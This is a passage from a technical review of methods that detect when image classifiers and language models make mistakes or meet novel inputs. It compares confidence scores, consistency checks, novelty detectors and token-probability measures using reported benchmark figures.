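| CIFAR-10, wide network | Ordinary | 95.9% | 93.1% | | |
| | OpenMix | 97.2% | 94.8% | 48% | 73% |
| | Flat minima | 96.6% | 95.7% | 43% | 43% |
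| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | Ordinary | 73.3% | 84.9% | | |
| | OpenMix | 75.8% | 85.8% | 15% | 83% |
| | Flat minima | 75.6% | 87.4% | 19% | 62% |
| CIFAR-100, wide network | Ordinary | 80.8% | 88.5% | | |
| | OpenMix | 82.6% | 89.1% | 15% | 86% |
| | Flat minima | 82.2% | 89.9% | 16% | 64% |

Higher accuracy accounted for most of OpenMix's benefit in three of the four cases and about half in the other. Flat minima improved the ranking more. The clearest example is ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy hardly changed but AUROC rose by 3.9 points. Weight averaging alone lowered accuracy there from 94.3% to 94.1% but raised AUROC to 93.8%. The split between accuracy and ranking is approximate, because computing the effect of AUROC first would change the shares by up to 12 points.

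A comparison with RegMixup, a later variant of mixup, shows that OpenMix does more than raise accuracy. On the wide network, both methods were 97.1% to 97.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, but AUROC was 94.8% with OpenMix and 92.3% with RegMixup. On CIFAR-100, the difference in AUROC was only 0.7 points, again at nearly equal accuracy. RegMixup is a weak standard for ranking, though, because its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was lower than with ordinary training on all three networks.

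On CIFAR-10, adding OpenMix to flat-minima training raised the wide network's accuracy to 97.3% and its AUROC slightly, to 95.9%.

These gains in AUROC are often larger than those ConfidNet achieved on the same data sets, and the methods need no labelled errors. But most of the evidence comes from small images and from the group that proposed the methods. On Tiny ImageNet, flat minima raised AUROC by 1.5 points and accuracy by 2.5 points with a ResNet-50, but raised AUROC by only 0.4 points and accuracy by 1.5 points with a ResNet-18.

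### Averaging over networks and views

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks and uses the largest average as the confidence score. Each network's score contains some error that depends on the accidents of its training, and averaging reduces this part. If the errors have variance *v* and a correlation of *r* between any two networks, the variance of the average over *M* networks is

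$$r\,v + \frac{(1-r)\,v}{M}$$

Averaging five networks with independent errors would cut the variance to a fifth of a single network's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to 0.6 of a single network's, and adding more networks could not bring it below 0.5. Networks trained on the same data tend to share many mistakes, which may be why ensembles didn't reliably rank errors better in the medical benchmark.

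A full ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) instead tested five separately trained last layers on one shared, frozen network. This adds very little computation, because the shared network runs only once per image, but AUROC rose only from 85.1% to 85.4%. The five last layers receive the same features, so their errors are probably highly correlated, which would explain the small gain.

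Averaging the classifier's confidence over several views of the same image worked better in one of their tests. They made the views by flipping each image and shifting it by two pixels. On 14 networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9%, about as much as OpenMix gained on that data set, without any retraining. Each extra view requires one more run of the network. On 13 other networks, where only the last layer was trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 86.5% with or without averaging.

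### Does a prediction survive small changes to the image?

A detector can check whether the prediction stays the same across altered images, instead of averaging over them. If the ape-and-bear classifier labels a photograph "ape" but switches to "bear" when someone rotates the photograph by two degrees, the prediction looks fragile.

Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild changes: a small rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same. Confidence deviation is the average change in the softmax score. The consistency score combines them:

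$$\text{consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{stability} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\text{deviation})$$

If five of the six changes leave the label alone and the softmax score moves by 0.10 on average, the consistency score is 0.87.

A simple inequality shows why this score may tell us little that is new. Let the logit margin *γ* be the winning logit's lead over the runner-up on the original image, and let **Δ** be the list of changes in all the logits when the image is altered. For the label to flip, the winner's fall and a rival's rise must together make up the whole lead. It follows that

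$$\gamma \le |\Delta_{\text{winner}}| + \max_{j \ne \text{winner}} |\Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

where ‖**Δ**‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose the logits are 3 for "ape" and 1 for "bear", so the margin is 2. The smallest change that can flip the label lowers "ape" by 1 and raises "bear" by 1. Then ‖**Δ**‖ is √2, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

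Whether altering an image flips its predicted label depends on the original margin and on how the logits move. A detector can already compute the margin from the original logits. Checking whether the label flips can therefore improve on those logits only if the alteration tends to move the logits differently for errors than for correct predictions with the same original logits.

The inequality doesn't rule this out, so Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 51.5%, barely better than guessing, and only 37 of 84 runs were above 50%. Adding the movement and label stability to a model that already used the margin raised AUROC by just 0.3 points.

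On clean images, the consistency score did worse than the softmax score for every type of classifier. In the table, "frozen" means that only a new last layer was trained on the task.

| Classifiers | AUROC, softmax score | AUROC, consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks, four data sets | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| Frozen vision transformers, four data sets | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
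| 13 varied frozen networks, CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 77.8% |

On the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score trailed the softmax baseline by 5.7 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.3), and it was worse in all 16 combinations of network and data set. It requires seven runs of the network per image, with a measured slowdown of 8 to 15 times. Among predictions with a softmax score of at least 0.90, label stability alone had an AUROC of 50.8%, where chance is 50%, so it was useless for finding the confident errors that a second signal would ideally catch.

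Retinal scans show that errors can be stable. A frozen ResNet-18 was right on only 63% of the scans, yet 91% of its predicted labels stayed the same after the changes. Drusen, a type of deposit in the eye, made up 8% of the training scans but a quarter of the test scans. The classifier recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other predictions. Training had biased it towards other classes, and increasing an image's brightness does not correct that bias.

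The inequality can still be used to certify that a prediction is unlikely to flip. Kalita and Singh use unlabelled images to estimate how far the logits usually move, then certify predictions whose margin is larger. With a permitted failure rate of 5%, they certified 23% of images, and almost none of the certified labels flipped. The certified predictions were 98.9% accurate, compared with 82.6% for the rest. But certification is a high threshold on the margin, so it can't rank predictions better than the margin does.

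### Noise and deliberate attacks

Consistency adds information when the original logits are misleading. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the average softmax score was 38 points higher than the accuracy. The consistency score had an AUROC 5 to 11 points higher than the margin's on these images. Blurring was the most useful change, and on its own it gave an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 75.3% for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, the consistency score did about 4 points worse than the margin.

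Kalita and Singh trained a model on confidence and consistency together. Adding consistency raised AUROC by 13 points when the training data included labelled examples of the noise used in the test. The gain fell to 6.7 points when the training data included only other corruptions, some of them other kinds of noise, and to 0.2 points when it included no noise at all. When blur was the corruption left out of training, adding consistency lowered AUROC by 4.6 points.

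The plain consistency score needs no labels and still beat the margin on noisy images, so their conclusion that consistency helps only under a shift that someone has already observed and labelled is a little too strong. Someone who knows that a camera produces noisy pictures could use this score. But it would be the wrong choice for most other kinds of damage, so the user has to know what is wrong with the images.

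Adversarial attacks also produce misleading logits, by changing pixels slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer, often with high confidence. The consistency score separated clean images from very weakly attacked ones with an AUROC of 83%, while the softmax score had 37%, worse than guessing. Attackers who know about the check can try to make the wrong answer stable. When they put a lot of weight on stability, the consistency score failed completely, but only 6% of slightly stronger attacks still changed the prediction. With less weight on stability, 70% changed it, and the AUROC for detecting them was 67%.

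### Describing classes by their parts

A vision-language model such as CLIP compares images with text, so it can classify an image without training on the task. It normally compares the image with the class names and picks the closest. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) also compares the image with descriptions of each class, such as "humps on back" and "shaggy coat" for a camel.

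The ORCA method gives every class *K* descriptions and ranks all of them by how well they match the picture. Confidence is high when the top *K* all describe the same animal and low when they describe several. The simplest version predicts the class with the most descriptions in the top *K* and uses that class's share as the confidence score. If seven of the top ten describe a camel, it predicts "camel" with a score of 0.7. Another version gives more weight to higher-ranked descriptions.

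The table shows results for this weighted version with a vision transformer. An important baseline also uses descriptions, but it averages how well they match the picture for each class and takes the ordinary softmax score. EuroSAT and RESISC45 contain satellite and aerial images.

| Data set | AUROC (accuracy), class names with softmax score | AUROC (accuracy), averaged descriptions with softmax score | AUROC (accuracy), ORCA |
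|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% (88.9%) | 89.3% (88.8%) | 89.0% (90.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% (58.4%) | 82.5% (66.7%) | 83.4% (66.5%) |
| ImageNet | 79.4% (58.4%) | 80.8% (63.2%) | 80.9% (63.2%) |
| EuroSAT | 76.4% (41.1%) | 73.9% (48.5%) | 77.6% (50.0%) |
| RESISC45 | 77.9% (55.6%) | 77.5% (58.3%) | 78.2% (59.1%) |

On ImageNet, ORCA scored 1.5 points higher than class names but only 0.1 points higher than the averaged baseline, so nearly all of the gain came from the descriptions. On CIFAR-10, ORCA had a lower AUROC than that baseline. Its largest gain over averaging was 3.6 points, on EuroSAT, where averaging scored worse than class names alone. With this network on RESISC45, a baseline that averaged several phrasings of each class name had a slightly higher AUROC than ORCA, at 78.4%, although Nguyen and colleagues state that ORCA beat all the baselines on every measure for the satellite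 images.

ORCA did better at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, the share of errors accepted fell from 58.7% with class names to 52.7% with ORCA. The accuracy gains are harder to credit to the method because, for the data sets with many classes, Nguyen and colleagues chose the descriptions that best matched images of each class but made no similar selection for the class-name baseline.

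The descriptions can also help a person see why a prediction failed. When the model misclassified a ship near a road as a car, the best-matching descriptions included "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which suggests that the road caused the error.

### Adding motion and sound

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that recognise human actions from several types of input. All its tests combine video with optical flow, which records how parts of the picture move from one frame to the next, and some add sound. Optical flow is computed from the video and makes motion easier for a network to use, but in principle only sound adds new information.

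On one data set, combining video and optical flow found errors better than using either input alone. The softmax score of the combined prediction also beat three scores borrowed from novelty detection on that data set.

Liu and colleagues then looked at cases where the combined prediction is less confident than a prediction from one input alone. This happened more often when the combined prediction was wrong, with an increase of between 22% and 52% depending on the data set. A likely reason is that the inputs point to different actions. Their method, ACR, adds a penalty for such cases during training:

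$$L_{\text{conf}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\max(0,\ s_1 - s) + \max(0,\ s_2 - s)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the softmax score of the combined prediction, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores from the separate inputs. If video alone gives 0.9, optical flow 0.6 and the combination 0.7, the penalty is 0.1.

It seems odd to train away a pattern that helps reveal errors. Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty makes the network less confident in unreliable single inputs. But the network could also reduce the penalty by becoming more confident in the combined prediction, even when that prediction is wrong.

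ACR also creates artificial failures, much as OpenMix does, but without unrelated data. It swaps some video features with optical-flow features and gives part of the label to an extra outlier class, in proportion to the number of features swapped. As in OpenMix, the final confidence score is the softmax score over the original classes.

The ordinary softmax score was already a fairly strong baseline on three of the four data sets.

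| Data set | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | 74.3% | 76.5% |
| HAC | 82.1% | 89.3% |
| Kinetics-600 | 81.2% | 87.3% |

Liu and colleagues report that, in the tests where it helped most, ACR raised AUROC by 1.63% and lowered the share of errors accepted at the 95% threshold by 15.45% compared with the best earlier methods. Accuracy also improved. On EPIC-Kitchens, RegMixup, an earlier method, raised AUROC to 79.3% with nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training.

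Chance also has a large effect on the results for HAC, the smallest data set. The reported shares of accepted errors for the ordinary classifier are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests that it made only 39 errors on about 218 test clips. Catching one more error would lower the share by 2.6 percentage points.

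## Why is it hard to catch errors and novel inputs with one score?

Training with Outlier Exposure makes a classifier better at detecting novel inputs but often worse at separating its own errors from its correct predictions. An animal classifier in use receives difficult pictures of familiar animals and pictures of animals it never learned, and the user wants to catch the failures on both. One score can do this in principle, but it has to combine uncertainty about which familiar animal is in the picture with uncertainty about whether the animal is familiar at all. The right combination depends on facts about novel inputs that the training data don't contain.

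### The chance that accepting a prediction is a mistake

Let P(novel) be the chance, given the input *x*, that it belongs to a class the classifier never learned. If it does, the prediction is certainly wrong. If it doesn't, the prediction is wrong with probability 1 − *η*ₕ(*x*), where the correctness probability now refers only to familiar inputs. The risk of accepting the prediction is therefore

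$$\mathrm{risk}(x) = P(\text{novel}) + \bigl(1-P(\text{novel})\bigr)\bigl(1-\eta_h(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose the ape-and-bear classifier receives three photographs. A shows a partly hidden animal, B is sharp and shows something that looks like a bear but may be another species, and C is blurred but certainly shows an ape or a bear.

| Photograph | *η*ₕ | P(novel) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118 |
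| B | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.216 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0 + 1 × 0.40 = 0.400 |

A softmax score that equals *η*ₕ exactly ranks B above A, although accepting B is nearly twice as risky. A novelty detector that ranks only by P(novel) puts C first and accepts it, although the classifier's prediction for C has a 40% chance of being wrong. If novel inputs count as failures, accepting the photographs from lowest to highest risk (A, B, C) gives the lowest selective error at every coverage.

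### The right mixture depends on how common novel inputs are

P(novel) depends partly on the photograph and partly on where the classifier is used. Let *π* be the share of novel inputs among all inputs, and let *g*(*x*) be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often *x* occurs among novel inputs than among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{novel})}{1-P(\text{novel})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\; g(x)$$

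If the values for A, B and C came from a setting where 10% of inputs are novel, their likelihood ratios are 0.18, 2.25 and 0. The next table keeps these ratios and changes only *π*.

| Share of novel inputs | Risk of A | Risk of B | Risk of C | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.40 | C, A, B |

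The softmax score gives the best order when novel inputs are rare, and the novelty detector gives it when they are very common. At rates in between, neither gives the best order. The photographs and the classifier are the same in every row, so they alone don't determine which order is best.

With Chow's costs, an error costs 1 and a flag costs *d*, so the system should accept when the risk is at most *d*. Dividing by 1 − P(novel) turns this condition into

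$$\bigl(1-\eta_h(x)\bigr) + (1-d)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) \le d$$

The best rule thus adds the chance of an ordinary error to a weighted likelihood ratio. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove a more general version in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. They replace 1 − *d* with the extra loss from answering a novel input instead of flagging it, so the weight is larger when such answers do more harm. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive a rule of the same form for a user who can flag only a fixed share of inputs.

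A user who doesn't know *π* can instead set a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of novel inputs to accept. Franc's team proves that, within these limits, the rule with the lowest selective error on familiar inputs is again a weighted sum, with a weight that depends on the limits and not on *π*. Checking the second limit still requires examples of novel inputs.

They illustrate this with an artificial task in which each input is a single number. The three familiar classes are bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the novel inputs cluster tightly around 3, where the best classifier's confidence is about 91%. A detector must accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. The best possible error detector can't meet both limits at any threshold. The best possible novelty detector can, but it leaves a selective error of 15.7%, compared with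 13.3% for the best weighted sum.

The gain was smaller on real images. Franc and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, and combined the softmax score with the distance to nearby training images. At 80% coverage of familiar images, the combination lowered the selective error from 0.68% with the softmax score alone to 0.65%. It raised AUROC for novel images from 87.1% to 89.6%, but the distance alone also reached 89.6%. They chose the weight between the two scores on the same labelled images they used for evaluation. Since an extreme weight gives back either score alone, the combination could hardly do worse than either one.

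*From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes a simpler alternative, in which the system accepts a prediction only if its error score and novelty score each pass a threshold. Because this rule checks the scores separately, it ignores their combined risk. With thresholds of *η*ₕ ≥ 0.85 and P(novel) ≤ 0.15, for example, an input with values of 0.86 and 0.14 passes with a risk of 0.26, while an input with values of 0.84 and 0 is flagged with a risk of only 0.16. In the paper's experiments, a second score helped clearly with far novel inputs but only marginally with near ones. One of the paper's two measures uses the best pair of thresholds chosen in hindsight, so on that measure adding a second score can never do worse than using the softmax score alone.

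### What an exact softmax score leaves out

A classifier trained only on apes and bears learns the probability of "ape" assuming the animal is one of the two. Narasimhan's team shows that this probability can be badly misleading, even if the classifier learns it perfectly. Suppose meerkats also appear once the classifier is in use, and the true probabilities for three photographs are as follows.

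| Ape | Bear | Meerkat | Exact softmax score | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The softmax function divides the probabilities of "ape" and "bear" by their sum, so the probability of "meerkat" doesn't affect the score. The first two photographs therefore get the same score, and the third gets a much higher one although its prediction is almost certainly wrong. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no threshold on the softmax score gives the best decisions. They add that the largest logit can fail for the same reason.

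These are worst cases. Real networks often give novel inputs lower scores, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. *SCOD* (2024) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal rule for errors and novel inputs from familiar examples alone. The training set doesn't determine whether novel inputs will look nothing like apes or almost exactly like them, so every detector trained only on familiar data relies on a guess about what novel inputs will look like.

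### Adding a novelty signal without disturbing the error ranking

Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, proposed one such guess in 2022. Their method, SIRC, starts from the softmax score and lowers it when a second score *s*(*x*) suggests that the input is novel:

$$C(x) = -\bigl(1-p_{\max}(x)\bigr)\Bigl(1+e^{-b\,(s(x)-a)}\Bigr)$$

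One choice for *s* is the negative of the residual. In the training data, the features in the last hidden layer vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The residual is the length of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside those directions. A large residual suggests a novel input, so the minus sign gives such inputs a low *s*.

Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the average of *s* on familiar data, and *b* to one divided by the standard deviation. The second bracket is 1.05 for an average familiar input and varies only from 1.02 to 1.14 within one standard deviation of the average, so it seldom changes the order of familiar predictions. For an input five standard deviations below the average, it is 8.4. If that input has a softmax score of 0.98, its combined score is −0.17, which is lower than the −0.105 of an average input with a softmax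 score of 0.90.

If the softmax score is exactly 1, the first bracket is zero, so the multiplication gives *C* its highest possible value, however strange the input is. This can easily happen when a very confident network's scores round to 1.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on networks they trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives averages over five ResNet-50 networks, with an error rate of 19%, and nine sets of novel images. Both columns compare failures with correct predictions. Entropy is negated so that higher values mean more confidence. Energy is computed from the sum of the exponentiated logits, and ViM combines energy with the residual.

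| Score | AUROC, errors | AUROC, novel inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| SIRC, softmax score and residual | 90.4% | 92.6% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 90.1% | 93.4% |

SIRC improved the detection of novel inputs and left error detection unchanged, whereas energy and ViM lost eight to ten points on error detection. Xia and Bouganis explain that researchers can overlook this loss because novelty tests usually count misclassified familiar images as inputs to accept. A score can therefore do better on these tests by ranking the classifier's errors closer to its correct predictions.

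The averages also show how much the choice of score depends on *π*. When errors and novel inputs occur together, the overall AUROC is the average of the two columns, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. With a 19% error rate, novel inputs would have to make up about 58% of all inputs before ViM overtook the softmax score. SIRC with entropy would overtake it at about 2%. Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern when they measured performance at different shares of novel inputs. The softmax score is best when ordinary errors dominate, and the other scores gain on it as novel inputs become more common.

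However, most of SIRC's average gain comes from easy cases. When SIRC combined the softmax score with the residual, AUROC rose by 8.9 points on pictures of random noise, nearly two thirds of the total gain over the nine sets. On ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 familiar ones, AUROC was 85.5% with SIRC and 85.6% with the softmax score alone.

### A better formula with a worse estimate

Narasimhan's team points out that SIRC isn't optimal in general, because it multiplies the two doubts, whereas the optimal rule adds them. They put existing scores into the additive rule and compared it with SIRC on an ImageNet classifier, using eight sets of novel images. Half of the test inputs were novel, and accepting one carried three times the penalty of an ordinary error. They measured the average penalty for accepted predictions over all coverage levels, so lower is better.

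With the residual as the novelty score, the additive rule did best on five of the eight sets. On photographs of faces, its cost was 0.145, compared with 0.178 for SIRC and 0.241 for the softmax score. But on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen to mislead a trained network, its cost was 0.378, compared with 0.327 for SIRC and 0.325 for the softmax score. With the size of the feature vector as the novelty score, the additive rule did worse than the softmax score on all eight sets, while SIRC was never more than 0.007 worse than the softmax score.

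The additive rule is optimal only if its inputs are the true correctness probability and the true likelihood ratio. A poor estimate of the ratio can outweigh a good softmax score. SIRC limits the novelty signal's influence, which reduces both the harm from a bad signal and the benefit from a good one.

### Does feature distance help to find ordinary errors?

A measure of how unusual an image's features are might also reveal errors on familiar inputs. *ShiftGuard* tests this with a ResNet-18 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The paper's distance signal measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images combines this distance with the softmax score and entropy.

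Adding the distance to the classifier's outputs lowered AUROC from 92.4% to 88.1%. The harm was greatest among the most trusted predictions, where the top 5,000 contained 8 errors when ranked by entropy alone and 34 when ranked by the combination of three signals. At 90% coverage, the two rankings included almost the same number of errors, 281 and 286. The distance did carry some information about errors, with an AUROC of 82.2% on its own.

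*ShiftGuard* offers several explanations without testing them. The distance may mostly duplicate information in the softmax score. That could explain why adding it doesn't help, but not why it lowers performance by four points, because the regression could have given it zero weight. The loss more likely comes from how the signals were combined. Most correct predictions have softmax scores clustered near 1, so even a modest weight on a noisy distance can reorder them. Logistic regression fits weights that make the observed errors probable, and those weights may not give the best ranking.

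Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, report a much better result with a different distance and a different combination. Their method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures the distance from what remains to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, counting only images that the classifier got right. To put both signals on the same scale, CANARY replaces each with its percentile among correct predictions on validation images:

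$$S(x) = w \ln s_{\text{softmax}}(x) + (1-w)\ln s_{\text{distance}}(x)$$

Shin and Kim choose the *w* that gives the highest AUROC on clean validation images. A weight of 1 reproduces the softmax ranking, so a useless distance should do little harm. They tested five ImageNet classifiers on corrupted images and on photographs from other sources that show the training classes. CANARY matched or beat the softmax score on excess AURC in 382 of 385 comparisons, and its largest AUROC loss was 0.02 points.

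The gains were often small, and they shrank as the softmax score improved. Two versions of one vision transformer gained 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC. Shin and Kim also found that comparing an image with its predicted class, rather than with the whole training set, improved the distance by 5.6 points when used alone but by only about 0.2 points when combined with the softmax score. This supports the idea that the softmax score already captures much of what a feature distance measures.

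The two studies don't contradict each other. *ShiftGuard* tests a simple distance on clean CIFAR-10 images, using one training run, while CANARY was built for large classifiers under covariate shift. Neither study tested novel inputs.

### When two inputs have the same features

Combining signals better can't recover information they no longer contain, and a classifier discards information at every stage. Near any given input, small changes to the features noticeably affect the softmax score along only one direction. Shin and Kim point out that in a vision transformer with 768 features, this leaves 767 directions in which the features can shift slightly with almost no effect on the score.

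The logits keep more information, but they can also lose some. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, so with 200 classes the features can change in at least 1,848 independent directions without changing any logit. The residual can detect some of those changes, so it can help SIRC where the logits can't.

The features set a stricter limit. Suppose the ape-and-bear network has learned to use only the shape of the head, and 1,000 photographs produce exactly the same features. Of these, 900 show familiar animals, which the classifier gets right 95% of the time, and 100 show an unknown species with the same head shape. A detector that reads only the features must give all 1,000 the same score, however it is trained. Given only those features, the risk for each photograph is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. A detector that reads the photographs might use the tail to identify the unknown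 species, flag those 100 and accept the rest at a risk of 0.05.

This limit applies equally to trained heads, distances and residuals. It is most likely to matter for near novel inputs, which share many of the features the classifier uses for familiar classes.

### When the cause of a low score matters

Sharing a low score is a different and often harmless problem. If a blurred ape and a clear meerkat both get a softmax score of 0.55, a threshold of 0.80 correctly flags both. Xia and Bouganis note that a system that only has to reject bad predictions doesn't need to tell the two causes apart. The score doesn't show why a prediction is doubtful, but the features or the image may.

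The right response to a flagged photograph depends on why it was flagged. If the photograph is blurred, someone can take another. If it clearly shows an unusual ape, a person can label it, and retraining on similar examples may prevent the error next time. If it shows a meerkat, an annotator who has to choose between "ape" and "bear" will give it a false label, and retraining on that label would make the classifier worse. The developers need to add a class or decide that meerkats are outside the system's task.

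When a hospital sees a sudden rise in flagged scans, the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is a new scanner, the hospital needs labelled scans from that machine, but if it is a disease missing from the training data, more examples of the known diseases won't help. Keeping the error score and the novelty score separate gives staff a first clue to the cause, even if the system combines the scores to decide which scans to flag.

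### Errors as stand-ins for novel inputs

Setting a threshold for novel inputs normally requires examples of them, which developers often lack. DeVries and Taylor suggest instead using familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. They choose the threshold that best separates correct predictions from errors on held-out data, then use it to detect novel inputs.

The test used CIFAR-10 classifiers, with a mixture of other images as the novel inputs. The table gives the average of the share of familiar images flagged and the share of novel images accepted, so lower is better.

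| Network | Softmax score, threshold from novel images | Softmax score, threshold from errors | Confidence branch, threshold from novel images | Confidence branch, threshold from errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| Wide residual network | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG-13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Using errors instead of novel inputs to set the threshold worsened the softmax score's results by at most 0.6 points and the confidence branch's by up to 1.8, enough to put the branch behind the softmax score on DenseNet. The threshold set from errors was higher than the best one for novel inputs in every test. DeVries and Taylor call it conservative because it flags more inputs than necessary.

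This assumes that novel inputs score no higher than the classifier's errors. The ResNet-50 results from Xia and Bouganis show that the assumption sometimes fails. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 52% of the errors. It accepted a smaller share of the novel images in six of the nine sets, including 27% of frames from colonoscopy videos. In the other three sets, it accepted 57% of the noise pictures, 60% of ImageNet-O, and 60% of the images from classes that resembled familiar ones.

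A classifier's errors also don't show how common novel inputs will be. The average in the table gives equal weight to flagging a familiar image and accepting a novel one, whatever the mix of inputs. If one input in a thousand is novel, a threshold that flags 10% of familiar images produces about 100 unnecessary flags for every novel input.

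## Do trained probes beat output probabilities in language models?

A language model is also a softmax classifier, but its classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). It writes an answer one token at a time and computes new softmax probabilities for each. Users want to know whether the whole answer is right, and no single softmax score measures that.

Researchers have tried several ways of combining the token probabilities into one score. They have also trained probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's hidden activations to predict whether its answer is right. Probes often do better than the probabilities on the kind of question they were trained on, but much of that advantage can disappear on a new data set.

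### Turning token probabilities into one score

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer. For a question *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, it is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the score by a probability of at most 1, so long answers tend to score low. A common correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Perplexity, another popular score, ranks answers in the reverse order of this average. One can also use only the tokens that carry the answer, such as a name. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) includes baselines that take the mean, lowest or highest probability among those tokens.

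Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each word is one token. The model's first word is "Canberra" with probability 0.60, "Sydney" with probability 0.10 or "It" with probability 0.30. After "It", the model always writes "is", followed by "Canberra" with probability 0.90 or "Sydney" with probability 0.10. The table shows the average log-probability converted back into a probability.

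| Answer | Whole-answer probability | Average per token | Answer-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "It is Canberra" | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The two answers mean the same thing, but the short one has the higher whole-answer probability and the long one is higher on the other two scores. Adding three words that the model was certain to write would raise the long answer's average to 0.80 without changing its other scores. None of the scores measures the total probability of answering "Canberra" in either wording, which is 0.87.

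The label "MSP" can also confuse readers because papers use it for different scores. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the probability of the whole answer, while *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the largest token probability averaged over the answer.

### Sampling answers and asking the model

Semantic entropy deals with paraphrase directly. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same, and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups:

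$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p*ᶜ is the share of group *c*. In the example, the groups "Canberra" and "Sydney" have shares of 0.87 and 0.13, which gives an entropy of 0.39. Counting all four wordings separately would give 1.00 and make the model look much less certain. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) estimates semantic entropy from ten samples, which takes far more computation than reading off the probabilities of one answer. Semantic entropy also misses any error that the model repeats every time. For example, if all ten samples are "Sydney", the entropy is zero.

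A cheaper option is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, calls the resulting probability P(True). A study of medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), computes it from the first token of the reply:

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}$$

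If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

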